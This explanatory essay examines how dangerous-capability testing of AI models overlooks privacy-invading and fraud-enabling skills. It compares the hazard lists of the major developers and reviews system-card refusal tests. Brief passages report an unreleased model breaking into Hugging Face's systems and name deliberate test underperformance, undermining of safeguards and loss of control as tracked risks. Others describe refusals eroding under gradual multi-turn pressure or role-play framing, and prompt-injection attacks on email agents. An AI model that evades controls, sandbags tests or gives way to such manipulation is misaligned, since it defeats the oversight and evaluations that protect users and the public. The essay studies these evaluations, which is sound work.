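# What dangerous-capability tests of AI miss: privacy-invading and fraud-enabling skills outside the listed domains

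## What is threat-model-driven evaluation, and what can fall outside it?

Developers of advanced AI models test them before release for skills that could help someone cause serious harm. In these dangerous-capability tests, staff or hired experts give the model tasks and score what it produces. Most such tests start from a threat model, which is a written account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and which step an AI model would make easier. Threat-model-driven evaluation starts from a chosen threat model and measures only the skills listed in it.

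The evaluators' choice of threat models decides which skills anyone measures. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's overview of practice among its member AI developers, gives the usual subjects as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out on its own. Some developers also test for deception and for undermining human control. A listed domain is a risk area that a developer's safety framework or a regulator's code names for capability testing. An unlisted hazardous skill is something a model can do that enables serious harm but belongs to no listed domain. Candidates include working out a stranger's home town from their posts and writing a scam letter that mentions the recipient's dog by name.

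### How evaluators build such a test

Biological weapons, among the best-studied risks, illustrate this sequence. Evaluators begin with a harm, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, and then describe an actor, who matters as much as the harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which the harm becomes feasible. Each actor starts with some rungs in place, such as money, training or a laboratory, and a model can add more. Which added rungs matter depends on what the actor lacks, and a state weapons programme lacks different things from a chemistry student with a grudge. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, therefore separates the case of a person with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon from the case of novel weapons, where it considers rare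 expert talent the limiting factor.

Next, the evaluators ask domain experts what stops this actor today. The Frontier Model Forum calls such an obstacle a bottleneck, and its running example for novices is "wet lab" skill, the practical ability to handle biological material. Choosing the bottleneck is a judgement, and experts disagree about it. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the common view that tacit knowledge, which people learn only by doing, stops amateurs from making biological weapons. Their evidence includes a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. If they are right, a test of hands-on skill measures the wrong thing.

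Evaluators can't ask volunteers to grow a pathogen, so they write proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that stand in for the scarce step. One kind is a set of troubleshooting questions about virology experiments, with medical professionals' scores for comparison. In a more expensive kind, novices work through a harmless version of a long stretch of the plan, some with the model and some without.

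The next step is elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance. Publicly released models decline many biology questions, and those refusals would hide their ability to answer. Developers therefore keep versions with reduced safety restrictions for testing, and may train them further on the skill being tested. Poor elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an older example from computer security. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common type of memory error) in a benchmark. When another team ran the same model with better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

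The evaluators compare the score with a capability threshold, the level of skill at which the developer's framework requires added safeguards. These thresholds can be imprecise. In November 2026 Anthropic reported an exercise in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 for demanding biology work. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its threshold for novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi agreed with the decision but complained that nobody could tell what higher number would have changed it.

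The remaining step is to decide on safeguards, which developers sometimes do without proof of danger. Anthropic activated extra protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training work towards such weapons. In November 2026, OpenAI judged that its GPT-6.2 models met its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry and applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet, according to extracts that thezvi reprinted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

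### Capability, refusal and uplift

When people say an AI model "passed its safety tests," they may mean any of three kinds of test. A capability test measures whether the model, performing at its best, can do a task. A refusal test measures whether it declines a harmful request. An uplift study measures how much more a person achieves with the model than without it. A result on one is weak evidence about the others.

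The clearest demonstration comes from biology. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect on whether participants completed the multi-stage practical work. The models helped novices plan but did not measurably help them carry out the experiment. It is doubtful how far this gap carries over to fraud. A swindler still needs a way to receive the money, but most of the work is writing the message, which a capable model can do itself.

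Uplift studies are the rarest of the three, since they need people, time and a control group. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, found only one such trial, by Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

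Refusal takes much less work to test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a "safety index" that combines five sets of refusal tests, including one that checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks. The index measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they can do once somebody gets past the refusal. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how models behave in real situations. One reason is that a user can reframe a request little by little until the model goes along with it.

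### Three ways a skill escapes

Some skills go unmeasured because no threat model includes them. One is attribute inference, which means deducing facts about a person, such as home town or income, that the person did not state. For example, if someone posts under a pseudonym about a late bus, a local football result and the price of lunch, a reader with enough background knowledge can work out the city. This involves neither weapons nor hacking, so evaluators who work through the usual domains never test for it.

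A developer can close such a gap by writing the missing threat model, and Anthropic has partly done this. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) starts from the work of an intelligence analyst who has to find a person and establish their location. In one test, models had to locate the homes of anonymised Twitter users from a week of posts. They placed 17 people to within a kilometre using only what those people talked about and how, including dialect, slang, transit lines and sports teams. This skill now has a score, which threat models limited to biological and cyber threats could not have produced, though Anthropic notes that the tests do not measure uplift directly.

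Other skills do appear in a threat model, but only as one step of a larger attack. Spear phishing, a fraudulent message tailored to one recipient using facts about that person, is often the way into a company. An employee opens the attachment, and the intruder moves on through the network. Evaluators concerned with the network will score either the whole intrusion or the step that experts consider the bottleneck, which may not be the phishing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, evaluators can judge the risk low once they show that a model lacks one or more of the bottleneck abilities. A model that writes excellent phishing messages but cannot exploit a server could therefore be judged low-risk. Yet an equally good message from a supposed grandson in trouble can still trick a pensioner into sending money, because that fraud doesn't require exploiting a server.

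Evaluators can also recognize a dangerous skill but leave it unmeasured because they test only whether the model refuses to use it. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's test results, assesses chemical and biological skill against two capability thresholds. It places tracking and surveillance under "safeguards and harmlessness", where the model did worse than its predecessor in conversations of several turns. That result describes how the model responds to bad requests, but doesn't measure how well it could track somebody if it complied.

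Refusal tests also suit privacy skills badly because harmful and harmless requests can be worded identically. A holidaymaker and a stalker might both ask, "Where was this photo taken?" A model that always refused would be a worse product, and evaluators have no obvious way to score the reply on a test that rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

People are already misusing models in these areas. Anthropic's *threat intelligence report september 2026* (2026) lists surveillance, and scams and fraud, as two of the seven kinds of misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

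### Why general competence is a poor guide

The gaps matter more because a model's overall ability doesn't predict each particular skill, so evaluators can't test a few domains and infer the rest. A model can be expert at one narrow task and mediocre at a related one. In Anthropic's targeting and weapons tests, for example, Claude Opus 5 wrote the best drone guidance software of the five models tested, with hits on a parked, brightly coloured vehicle in 80% of simulated launches against 70% for Claude Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was much better at locating photographs, with a median error of 37 km against 181 km for Opus 5.

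A common shortcut is to compare a new model with one the developer already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer may infer that it is acceptable too, without a full round of tests. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. It prefers benchmarks that correlate strongly with performance across specialised domains, but concedes that two models can look alike on general tests while one has improved in a narrow domain that matters for risk. It leaves domain experts to spot such cases, but they have to know which domain to check, and that depends on the threat model.

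### The assumption underneath

The method assumes that evaluators have thought of every relevant threat. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain why in *Declare and Justify*. They describe the usual workflow in four steps: assess how a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks, try to get the model to do them, and, if it can, take some action such as withholding release. They question the unstated inference that a model probably lacks dangerous capabilities and is safe to deploy if evaluators cannot get it to perform well on the proxies. That inference requires comprehensive threat modelling, adequate elicitation, and valid proxies, meaning that no model could do the dangerous task while failing the proxy.

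For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluators might be able to justify the assumption about threats, but evaluators would have to find every route that malicious actors could find and be justifiably confident that they had. In the companion paper on what evaluations can and cannot do, they call it "extremely likely" that the evaluations of 2024 overlooked important threats. A successful test shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but no test can rule out greater ability. They also argue that because models train on far more varied material than any person reads, their abilities need not resemble a human's. Evaluators who imagine threats by thinking of dangerous people may therefore miss the ones that no dangerous person could previously carry out.

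Still, there are good reasons to start from threat models. The number of things a model can do has no obvious limit, and a score means little until someone specifies whom the model would help and to do what. As CSIS argues, an impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous one. Full simulations are also too expensive to run on every model, so evaluators have to choose. And the Frontier Model Forum treats threat modelling as a continuing process, which may draw on observations of earlier models in use. But these reasons don't justify concluding that a model is safe because it failed the tests evaluators happened to write.

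Comprehensive threat modelling is also the hardest of the three assumptions to check. Another team can expose weak elicitation by trying harder and getting a much higher score, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo. A threat that nobody wrote down has no test, so a later team has no score to overturn. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development where the justification is inadequate. Few developers would accept the halt, but some of the disclosure has begun. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a numbered claim in its argument about misalignment, which concerns models that act against their developer's intentions. That argument doesn't cover what a fraudster or a stalker can do with a model that works as intended.

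## Which hazards are on the lists, and why these?

The threat models that have the most effect in practice are the ones developers write into their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which skills it tests for, what level of skill requires action, and what the company will do at that level. If the framework omits a skill, a model can excel at it without the policy requiring the company to test for it or act.

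### Four lists side by side

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, last updated its list in April 2025. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company measures a few Tracked Categories before every major release. It also keeps Research Categories for skills that it cannot yet measure rigorously or that could weaken its safeguards against the tracked risks.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level of cyber skill. No new version appears to be out yet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the existing threshold to confirm Astra's rating.

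Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, which are capability thresholds for severe harm. To set them, Google traces the main foreseeable paths to such a harm and works out the minimum skills a model would need. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, pairs each threshold with the company's own plans and with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own.

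The fourth list is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Code specifies four "systemic" risks that every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model must assess.

| Document | Main entries | Also named, on weaker or more open terms | How bad the harm has to be |
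|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy; deliberate underperformance in tests; autonomous replication; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological weapons | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; AI research and development | Harmful manipulation (exploratory); stealth and situational awareness | Severe harm, with some lower levels for "significant" harm |
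| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields | Other harms fall to the Usage Policy and to research on social effects | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems |
| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Any further systemic risk that the developer identifies | Large-scale effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society |

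All four lists include chemical and biological weapons, but none includes privacy or fraud. The closest any list comes to fraud is OpenAI's entry for long-range autonomy, which means carrying out a long series of actions without human direction. The definition mentions "successful social engineering attacks when needed", which means tricking people into giving access or information, but only as a step towards something like a large cyberattack.

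Leaving a hazard off the list can decide whether a model is released. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the listed levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release, because it should lack the skills to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. Being very good at writing scam letters would not change that result, though Google has other safety practices for lesser risks.

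### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI publishes an explicit test for what belongs on its list, which it drew up partly from a similar framework by Meta. A skill becomes a Tracked Category only if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the skill to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt a test whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
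- Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome as described with the tools of about 2021, whether because of its scale, its cost or the kind of person doing it.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome happens, people feel the severe harm at once, or no feasible remedy can stop it from following.

OpenAI defines "severe harm" as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Four of the test's five definitions refer to severe harm; the exception is "net new". It is therefore hard for a skill whose worst effects stay below that threshold to meet those four, even if everyone agrees that the skill is real, new and easy to measure.

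The risk of a novice creating and releasing a dangerous virus clearly meets the criteria for listing. Biologists can describe the path from idea to release, and OpenAI has tests for five stages along it. A release could kill thousands of people. Most novices could not have carried one out in 2021, and nobody can undo an epidemic once it has spread.

Two examples involve skills outside the lists. In the first, a gang connects a model to a leaked customer database. The model looks up the relatives, employers and recent purchases of several million people and writes each person a message that uses those details. In the second, a man gives a model the photographs and posts of a former partner who moved away to escape him, and asks where she lives. OpenAI has not published a verdict on either example under its framework, so this section applies the framework's wording to them.

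Both cases have a short, **plausible** causal path to harm. The gang sends the messages and some people pay, and the man gets a street name and goes there. Whether either path leads to *severe* harm, as the definition requires, depends on the numbers under the severity criterion.

The requirement that a hazard be **measurable** excludes neither fraud nor locating people. Testers could show the gang's messages to consenting volunteers and count how many would respond. That count would track only part of the potential loss, which also depends on whether the gang has accounts to receive the money and how quickly banks react. But biology tests have the same weakness, since a score on troubleshooting questions does not establish that somebody could grow a virus. It would be inconsistent to reject fraud on this ground and accept biology. Locating people is even easier to score, because each test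 case has a correct address, and Anthropic has already measured the skill in its work on military targeting.

Stalking does not meet OpenAI's criterion that a harm be severe. Each stalker usually pursues one person, so a model would have to help cause thousands of separate deaths or grave injuries to reach the bar. The definition also leaves out most of what stalking does to people. A woman who gives up her job and moves house again has not suffered a grave injury, and her economic loss is negligible by this measure.

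Fraud is harder to dismiss. To reach $200 billion, swindlers would need to take $1,000 each from 200 million people, or $10,000 each from 20 million. A single gang is unlikely to manage that, but all the gangs using a capable model might over several years. Only the losses they could not have caused without the model should count against it. One could still argue for listing fraud, because OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not require the damage to come from one incident or occur within one year.

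**Net new.** Swindlers in 2021 could send a generic message to millions of people or a carefully researched one to a few, but they could not cheaply send researched messages to millions. OpenAI's wording counts scale and cost, so there is a good case that mass personalised fraud is new. Whether stalking counts as new depends on how the outcome is described. Stalkers found their former partners long before language models existed, sometimes by hiring a private investigator. But the outcome may well be new if it is described as "a man with no investigative skill finds his former partner's street from one photograph, in minutes and almost for free".

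The requirement that harm be **instantaneous or irremediable** most clearly excludes fraud. Losses in the hundreds of billions would build up through millions of thefts, and meanwhile banks could delay suspicious payments, police could issue warnings, and the developer could close the gang's accounts. An advocate who adds up years of losses to satisfy the severity criterion is therefore describing a gradual harm that society has time to resist. The stalking case fully meets the requirement, since a victim feels an attack at once and nobody can make the attacker forget her address, but the harm happens to too few people.

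So fraud fails mainly because the damage is slow and open to remedy, and stalking fails because OpenAI counts victims by the thousand.

### How entries come and go

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracked. The category bore on fraud because a scam message has to persuade. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, but it did not name the criterion they failed. Its explanation is mostly about politics. It cited its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for labelling AI-made content. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". That may be true of propaganda, but it hardly addresses the risk that a model could talk individual people out of their savings.

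The same update allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards in some circumstances if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety and security experts disagreed about the changes, and that some praised the company for publishing the framework voluntarily.

OpenAI also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories in 2025, despite the severe harm they can cause. It explained that much of the necessary expertise is secret, so the subject "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context", and that a bomb-maker also faces physical barriers such as obtaining fissile material. OpenAI moved the capability to its Research Categories and still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons. A skill can therefore leave the main list partly because the company cannot test it properly.

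Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. A model meets Google's current threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of interactions with the model, in a way that would reasonably result in severe harm. Google calls this exploratory and says research on the subject is at an early stage.

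Google keeps manipulation on its list, though it accepts much of the reasoning that would keep such a risk off OpenAI's. It notes that harm from manipulation would arrive more slowly than other harms and that society has ways to defend itself, but it treats these only as reasons against very costly security for the model. The two companies therefore differ less about the facts than about the purpose of a list. OpenAI's approach excludes slow harms, while Google's includes them and treats them proportionately.

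Google's entry fits fraud poorly because its definition describes people whose minds change while they interact with a model. If a swindler has a model write a letter and then mails it himself, the victim never interacts with the model. A chatbot that kept up a false romance with a victim for three months would come closer to the definition, provided the total harm was severe.

In April 2026 Google added a lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that could cause significant but not severe harm. One applies to weapons, where a model might help people with low to medium resources carry out a less destructive attack. Another applies to a model whose situational awareness and stealth are good enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control. The new levels cover less severe harm in domains that were already on the list. Manipulation and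 cyberattack have no such level so far, although Google says it may add levels for other risks.

Most of the threshold changes described in Anthropic's (2026) history of its policy also concern existing domains. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and split its threshold for AI research into two. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat model more closely. These refinements are useful, but experts can suggest them only where there is already a threshold to criticise, and unlisted skills have none.

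OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, planned for unknown risks more explicitly than version 2 does. It included a process for identifying them, according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, part of a database of AI laws and policies. In version 2, OpenAI looks for new risk categories through periodic reviews and what it calls a holistic risk assessment, which draws on its own research and on outside experts.

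OpenAI's rewrite of its safety rules could widen the list again, since the company plans to involve outside organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the events that prompted the rewrite involved cyberattack, which was already a tracked category, and the changes OpenAI has announced are mostly about monitoring and security. The breach is still a warning about relying on forecasts. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do in cyberattack, one of the three areas it watches most closely.

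### The European duty to look further

Of the four lists, only the EU Code's comes with a legal route for adding risks. Signatories must assess the four specified risks and also look for other systemic risks that their models could create. The AI Act defines systemic risks by their possible large-scale effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Privacy and the protection of personal data are fundamental rights under EU law, so the risk that a model would let anyone uncover the home town and income of millions of pseudonymous writers would seem an obvious candidate.

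OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary under the Code, describes an analysis that drew on internal research, independent experts and government agencies. The analysis identified the four risks the Code had already specified: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Neither privacy nor fraud is among them.

The document also covers OpenAI's duties under a Californian law, and it sets a far lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework does. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. Large-scale fraud could plausibly reach a billion dollars, but the gang with the customer database commits a million small thefts rather than causing one large loss. OpenAI gives these figures as examples, so it could choose to include cumulative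 losses.

Two of OpenAI's definitions come close to covering fraud. Loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would amount to extortion or theft if a human did it, so it covers a model that steals on its own initiative but not a person who steals with a model's help. The definition of harmful manipulation begins with the broad phrase "strategic distortion of human behavior", which would include a confidence trick, but all the examples that follow are political, such as influence operations and election interference.

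OpenAI also treats manipulation less strictly than the other three hazards. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, and divides each into three tiers of capability. It has no such tiers for manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release may address that hazard better than testing beforehand. OpenAI thus restored persuasion to its public commitments about a year after removing it from the Preparedness Framework, but without a capability threshold. When OpenAI (2026) published the new document, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

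OpenAI's answer doesn't show what other signatories have done. Anthropic, for instance, uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its own policy. Public summaries may also leave out risks that a developer discusses with regulators. But if a company as large as OpenAI can search for further systemic risks and publish only the four it was given, the duty to look further has so far added little to the lists.

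### The case for keeping the lists short

The best argument for a short list is that testing before release is most valuable where learning after release would come too late. The first wave of a new fraud does real damage, but people then learn to recognise the trick, banks change their checks, developers block the accounts, and the next wave earns less. With an engineered epidemic, the first failure could kill more people than every later improvement could save. OpenAI similarly says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

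A list also has to be short for the promises attached to it to be credible. If a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in any tracked category, the company commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nobody would make that promise about scam letters, since any model that writes good business correspondence can probably write those too. A company that put fraud on the same list would soon have to stop development or ignore its own rule. If it ignored the rule for fraud, outsiders would have less reason to trust the company to follow it for epidemics.

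Safeguards take substantial computing power. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing power required. Careful testing also takes a lot of work. OpenAI backs up its automated tests with laboratory studies, expert attempts to misuse the model and outside evaluations, and it releases models more often than it used to. The experts may be rare, since Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns specialists of whom it thinks there might be only hundreds in the world. A safety team that spends time testing photograph-guessing therefore has less time for pathogens.

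Shared domains also make results easier to compare. On weapons, the three companies describe the person they fear in similar terms. OpenAI describes a novice with a basic relevant technical background, Anthropic someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and Google an actor with low to medium resources. Outsiders can therefore put the companies' claims side by side and ask why they differ, which would be much harder if each developer tested thirty hazards of its own choosing.

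One possible explanation for the short lists is that other people are already dealing with the hazards left off them. Fraud and stalking are crimes, and police, courts and banks have long experience with them. A developer can also set rules for its users without setting a capability threshold. Anthropic leaves harms below the catastrophic level mainly to its Usage Policy, and Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reported that the company has since clarified that policy's position on deceptive activity and surveillance systems.

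### What short lists leave uncounted

Critics can reply that a rule based only on the worst single outcome can miss a harm with the same expected loss. To use invented figures, a 1% chance each year that a model contributes to a $300 billion catastrophe is an expected loss of $3 billion a year. If a million people each lose $3,000 a year to frauds that would not have worked without the model, the total is also $3 billion, and that loss is close to certain. OpenAI already treats a large enough financial loss as equivalent to mass death when deciding what belongs on its list, so it is difficult to say why the same loss should not count when it is spread across many people.

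Part of the answer is that a million households that each lose $3,000 will mostly recover, whereas one sudden loss of $300 billion might bring down institutions that everyone relies on. An epidemic could do far worse than either. Anthropic's concern with the destabilisation of global systems therefore makes sense. This is a good reason to put catastrophes first, but a weaker reason to leave the other harms unmeasured.

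The argument that society gets second chances also works better for fraud than for stalking. Banks and police can learn from earlier frauds and protect the next customer, but what society learns afterwards doesn't help a woman whose former partner has already found her new address. Existing law has the same limitation, since it usually acts once the harm is under way. Illegality also isn't enough to keep a hazard off the lists, because biological weapons are illegal and are still listed.

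Requiring that a hazard be measurable tends to favour hazards that someone has already measured. Biology has question sets, graders and human comparison scores partly because developers made it a priority and paid for them, and having these makes biology easier to keep on a list. An unlisted skill has no such budget, so it has fewer tests and looks less ready for inclusion. OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons shows this effect even where the potential harm is enormous. In a milder example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as fields where fast progress could threaten international security, but for now the company tests only AI research, partly because that is "more tractable to assess".

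In principle, OpenAI's Research Categories could help an unlisted skill get onto the main list, because they exist to develop threat models and tests for subjects that are not ready for it. But a skill qualifies for these categories only if it has the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm. Locating a stalking victim would be excluded here too, however good the test.

Much of the disagreement arises because listing a skill commits a company both to measure it and to act on the result. Almost all the arguments for short lists concern the second commitment. Halting a model's development because it can recognise a street would be absurd, and applying the protections meant for pathogens to that ability would be expensive. Measuring the ability and publishing the score would cost much less, since a computer can check a guessed location against the right one without a biologist's help.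 The worry about scarce experts has little force here, because the people who understand romance scams and stalking are mostly different from those who understand viruses.

Google's tracked levels show that a framework can set lighter obligations for lesser harms. A model that reaches a tracked level gets an assessment of the remaining risk, but doesn't need the full safety case (a structured argument that the risk is under control) that Google requires at higher thresholds. Google could add a tracked level for fraud or for locating people. It would first have to decide that harms to one person at a time belong in a framework for severe risks, and none of these companies has yet decided this.

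## How much privacy and fraud testing happens outside the lists?

Developers test for more than their safety frameworks require, and much of the extra testing follows from their usage policies. They publish the results in the system cards that accompany new models, and recent cards from Anthropic and OpenAI cover surveillance and fraud. But most of the published tests are refusal tests, which measure whether a model declines a request rather than how well it could carry it out.

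### Anthropic's tests of surveillance requests

In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports how the model handled harmful requests in seven languages and 16 areas of the company's usage policy. The model's "harmless response rate", the share of prompts where its reply did not help with the harm, was 96.34% through the API, the connection that software developers use, and 98.54% in the consumer app, where Anthropic adds safety instructions. Through the API, the model refused 0.09% of acceptable requests on the same subjects.

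The main figure is an average over all 16 areas, so it doesn't show how the model handled requests to defraud or follow someone. If each area had the same number of prompts, a model could score 96.34% with fifteen perfect areas and one at about 41%. The actual failures were more spread out, and Anthropic mentions illegal drugs and disordered eating as weak spots.

Under this definition, a reply that tries to help a scammer but is too clumsy to be useful might also count as harmless, since it did not facilitate the harm. If so, a new model could score worse than the old one just because it is more competent, even if it is no more willing to help.

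Anthropic tests surveillance more closely in conversations of several turns. Its policy experts describe an imaginary user, including the person's goal and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user and gradually tries to steer the tested model towards harm. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Tracking and surveillance has its own set of these conversations, which Anthropic updated for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 to keep up with new adversarial behaviour. Anthropic therefore tests this unlisted hazard regularly, and the tests can reveal problems. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 later did worse on such conversations than its predecessor.

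Long conversations can expose failures that single requests miss. On child safety, Opus 5 replied harmlessly to all harmful requests sent individually through the API, but behaved appropriately in only 86% of conversations. On suicide and self-harm, the figures were 99.28% and 69%. Anthropic grades the two kinds of test differently and warns against comparing conversation scores between areas, so these numbers can't be used to predict a score for surveillance, but they are a good reason to distrust a score near 100% based only on single requests.

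Anthropic's reviewers also read the transcripts and found that failures in several areas clustered in requests presented as a mock-up, fiction or role-play. This matters for fraud because a fake bank notice for a staff training slide can have exactly the same wording as one for a real victim. The reviewers also noticed that when Opus 5 refused to help with coordinated fake posting on social media, it sometimes explained its refusal in so much detail that the user could have learned how platforms detect such campaigns.

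### OpenAI's tests of fraud requests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra acts more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on harmful requests in agentic settings, where the model can take actions as well as write replies. It gives committing fraud as an example of such a request. The tests draw on difficult conversations with real users, and graders judge the model's actions along with its final message. This is a sensible way to test fraud, because a warning in the final message doesn't help if the model has already sent fraudulent letters.

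For ordinary chat, OpenAI reports a score for a category called "nonviolent illicit behavior". Fraud would fit there, but a single score for the category doesn't show how a model handled fraud. In an August 2026 update, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol 0.997 out of 1 in this category and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna 0.990, compared with 0.934 for GPT-5.3 Instant. In the earlier GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI had reported scores between 0.990 and 1.000 for four successive models. OpenAI built this test around cases its models had handled badly, because an older test had become too easy, but scores in this category are now close to the maximum again.

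These scores measure compliance with policy. OpenAI explains that its test for GPT-5.6 checks that the model did not produce output the company's rules disallow. A reply that the rules permit passes, no matter how the user later uses it.

Biology shows how much more a card can reveal about a listed domain. For GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, OpenAI publishes three kinds of result:

- On a virology troubleshooting test the model scored 50.6%, well above the 31% that OpenAI uses as an indicator of its "High" threshold.
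- It responded safely to 99.8% of the most serious biology prompts in a refusal test.
- It withstood 81.3% of serious biology jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model past its refusals.

Readers can conclude that GPT-6 Sol is skilled at virology, nearly always declines plainly dangerous requests, and can sometimes be tricked into complying. They cannot draw similar conclusions about fraud, because the capability assessment covers only OpenAI's three Tracked Categories. The company's fixed set of jailbreak prompts covers biology, cybersecurity, and violence, but not fraud or surveillance.

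The missing jailbreak figure could be important. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the serious biology prompts in the ordinary refusal test but withstood only 10.3% of the serious biology jailbreaks. OpenAI expected a low score because it had designed the jailbreaks to defeat earlier models, and it says they do not represent normal use. But a persistent fraudster is not a normal user either, and the score of 0.997 on nonviolent crime doesn't show how well the model would resist one.

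### Whose privacy do the tests protect?

Privacy tests in system cards often measure whether the model protects its own user. OpenAI ran a large one for "dots", always-on agents that read a person's email and carry out tasks without waiting for instructions. An automated attacker wrote malicious emails meant to make the agent reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. In each of 100 runs, the agent received 334 ordinary emails and 166 malicious ones. None of the 16,600 malicious emails succeeded. A second attacker, which refined its emails after each failure, also failed in all 2,638 valid attempts.

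This kind of test measures whether an agent resists fraud aimed at it and its owner. This matters because an assistant with access to someone's inbox and bank account is an obvious target. But it does not cover a user who wants to harm someone else, so an agent could pass all of these tests and still be excellent at finding a stranger's address for its owner.

### A 98% refusal rate, worked through

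Two models with the same refusal scores can differ in how much harm they do. In an invented example, testers send each model 1,000 openly harmful requests, such as "My ex is hiding from me. Where is the house in this photo?" Both models refuse 980 and answer 20. The testers also send 1,000 holiday photos with the question "Where was this taken?" Both models answer all of them, as they should, but model A identifies the right place 10% of the time and model B 90%.

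| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests refused | 98% | 98% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0% |
| Correct locations among the answers | 10% | 90% |
| People found after 1,000 openly harmful requests | 2 | 18 |
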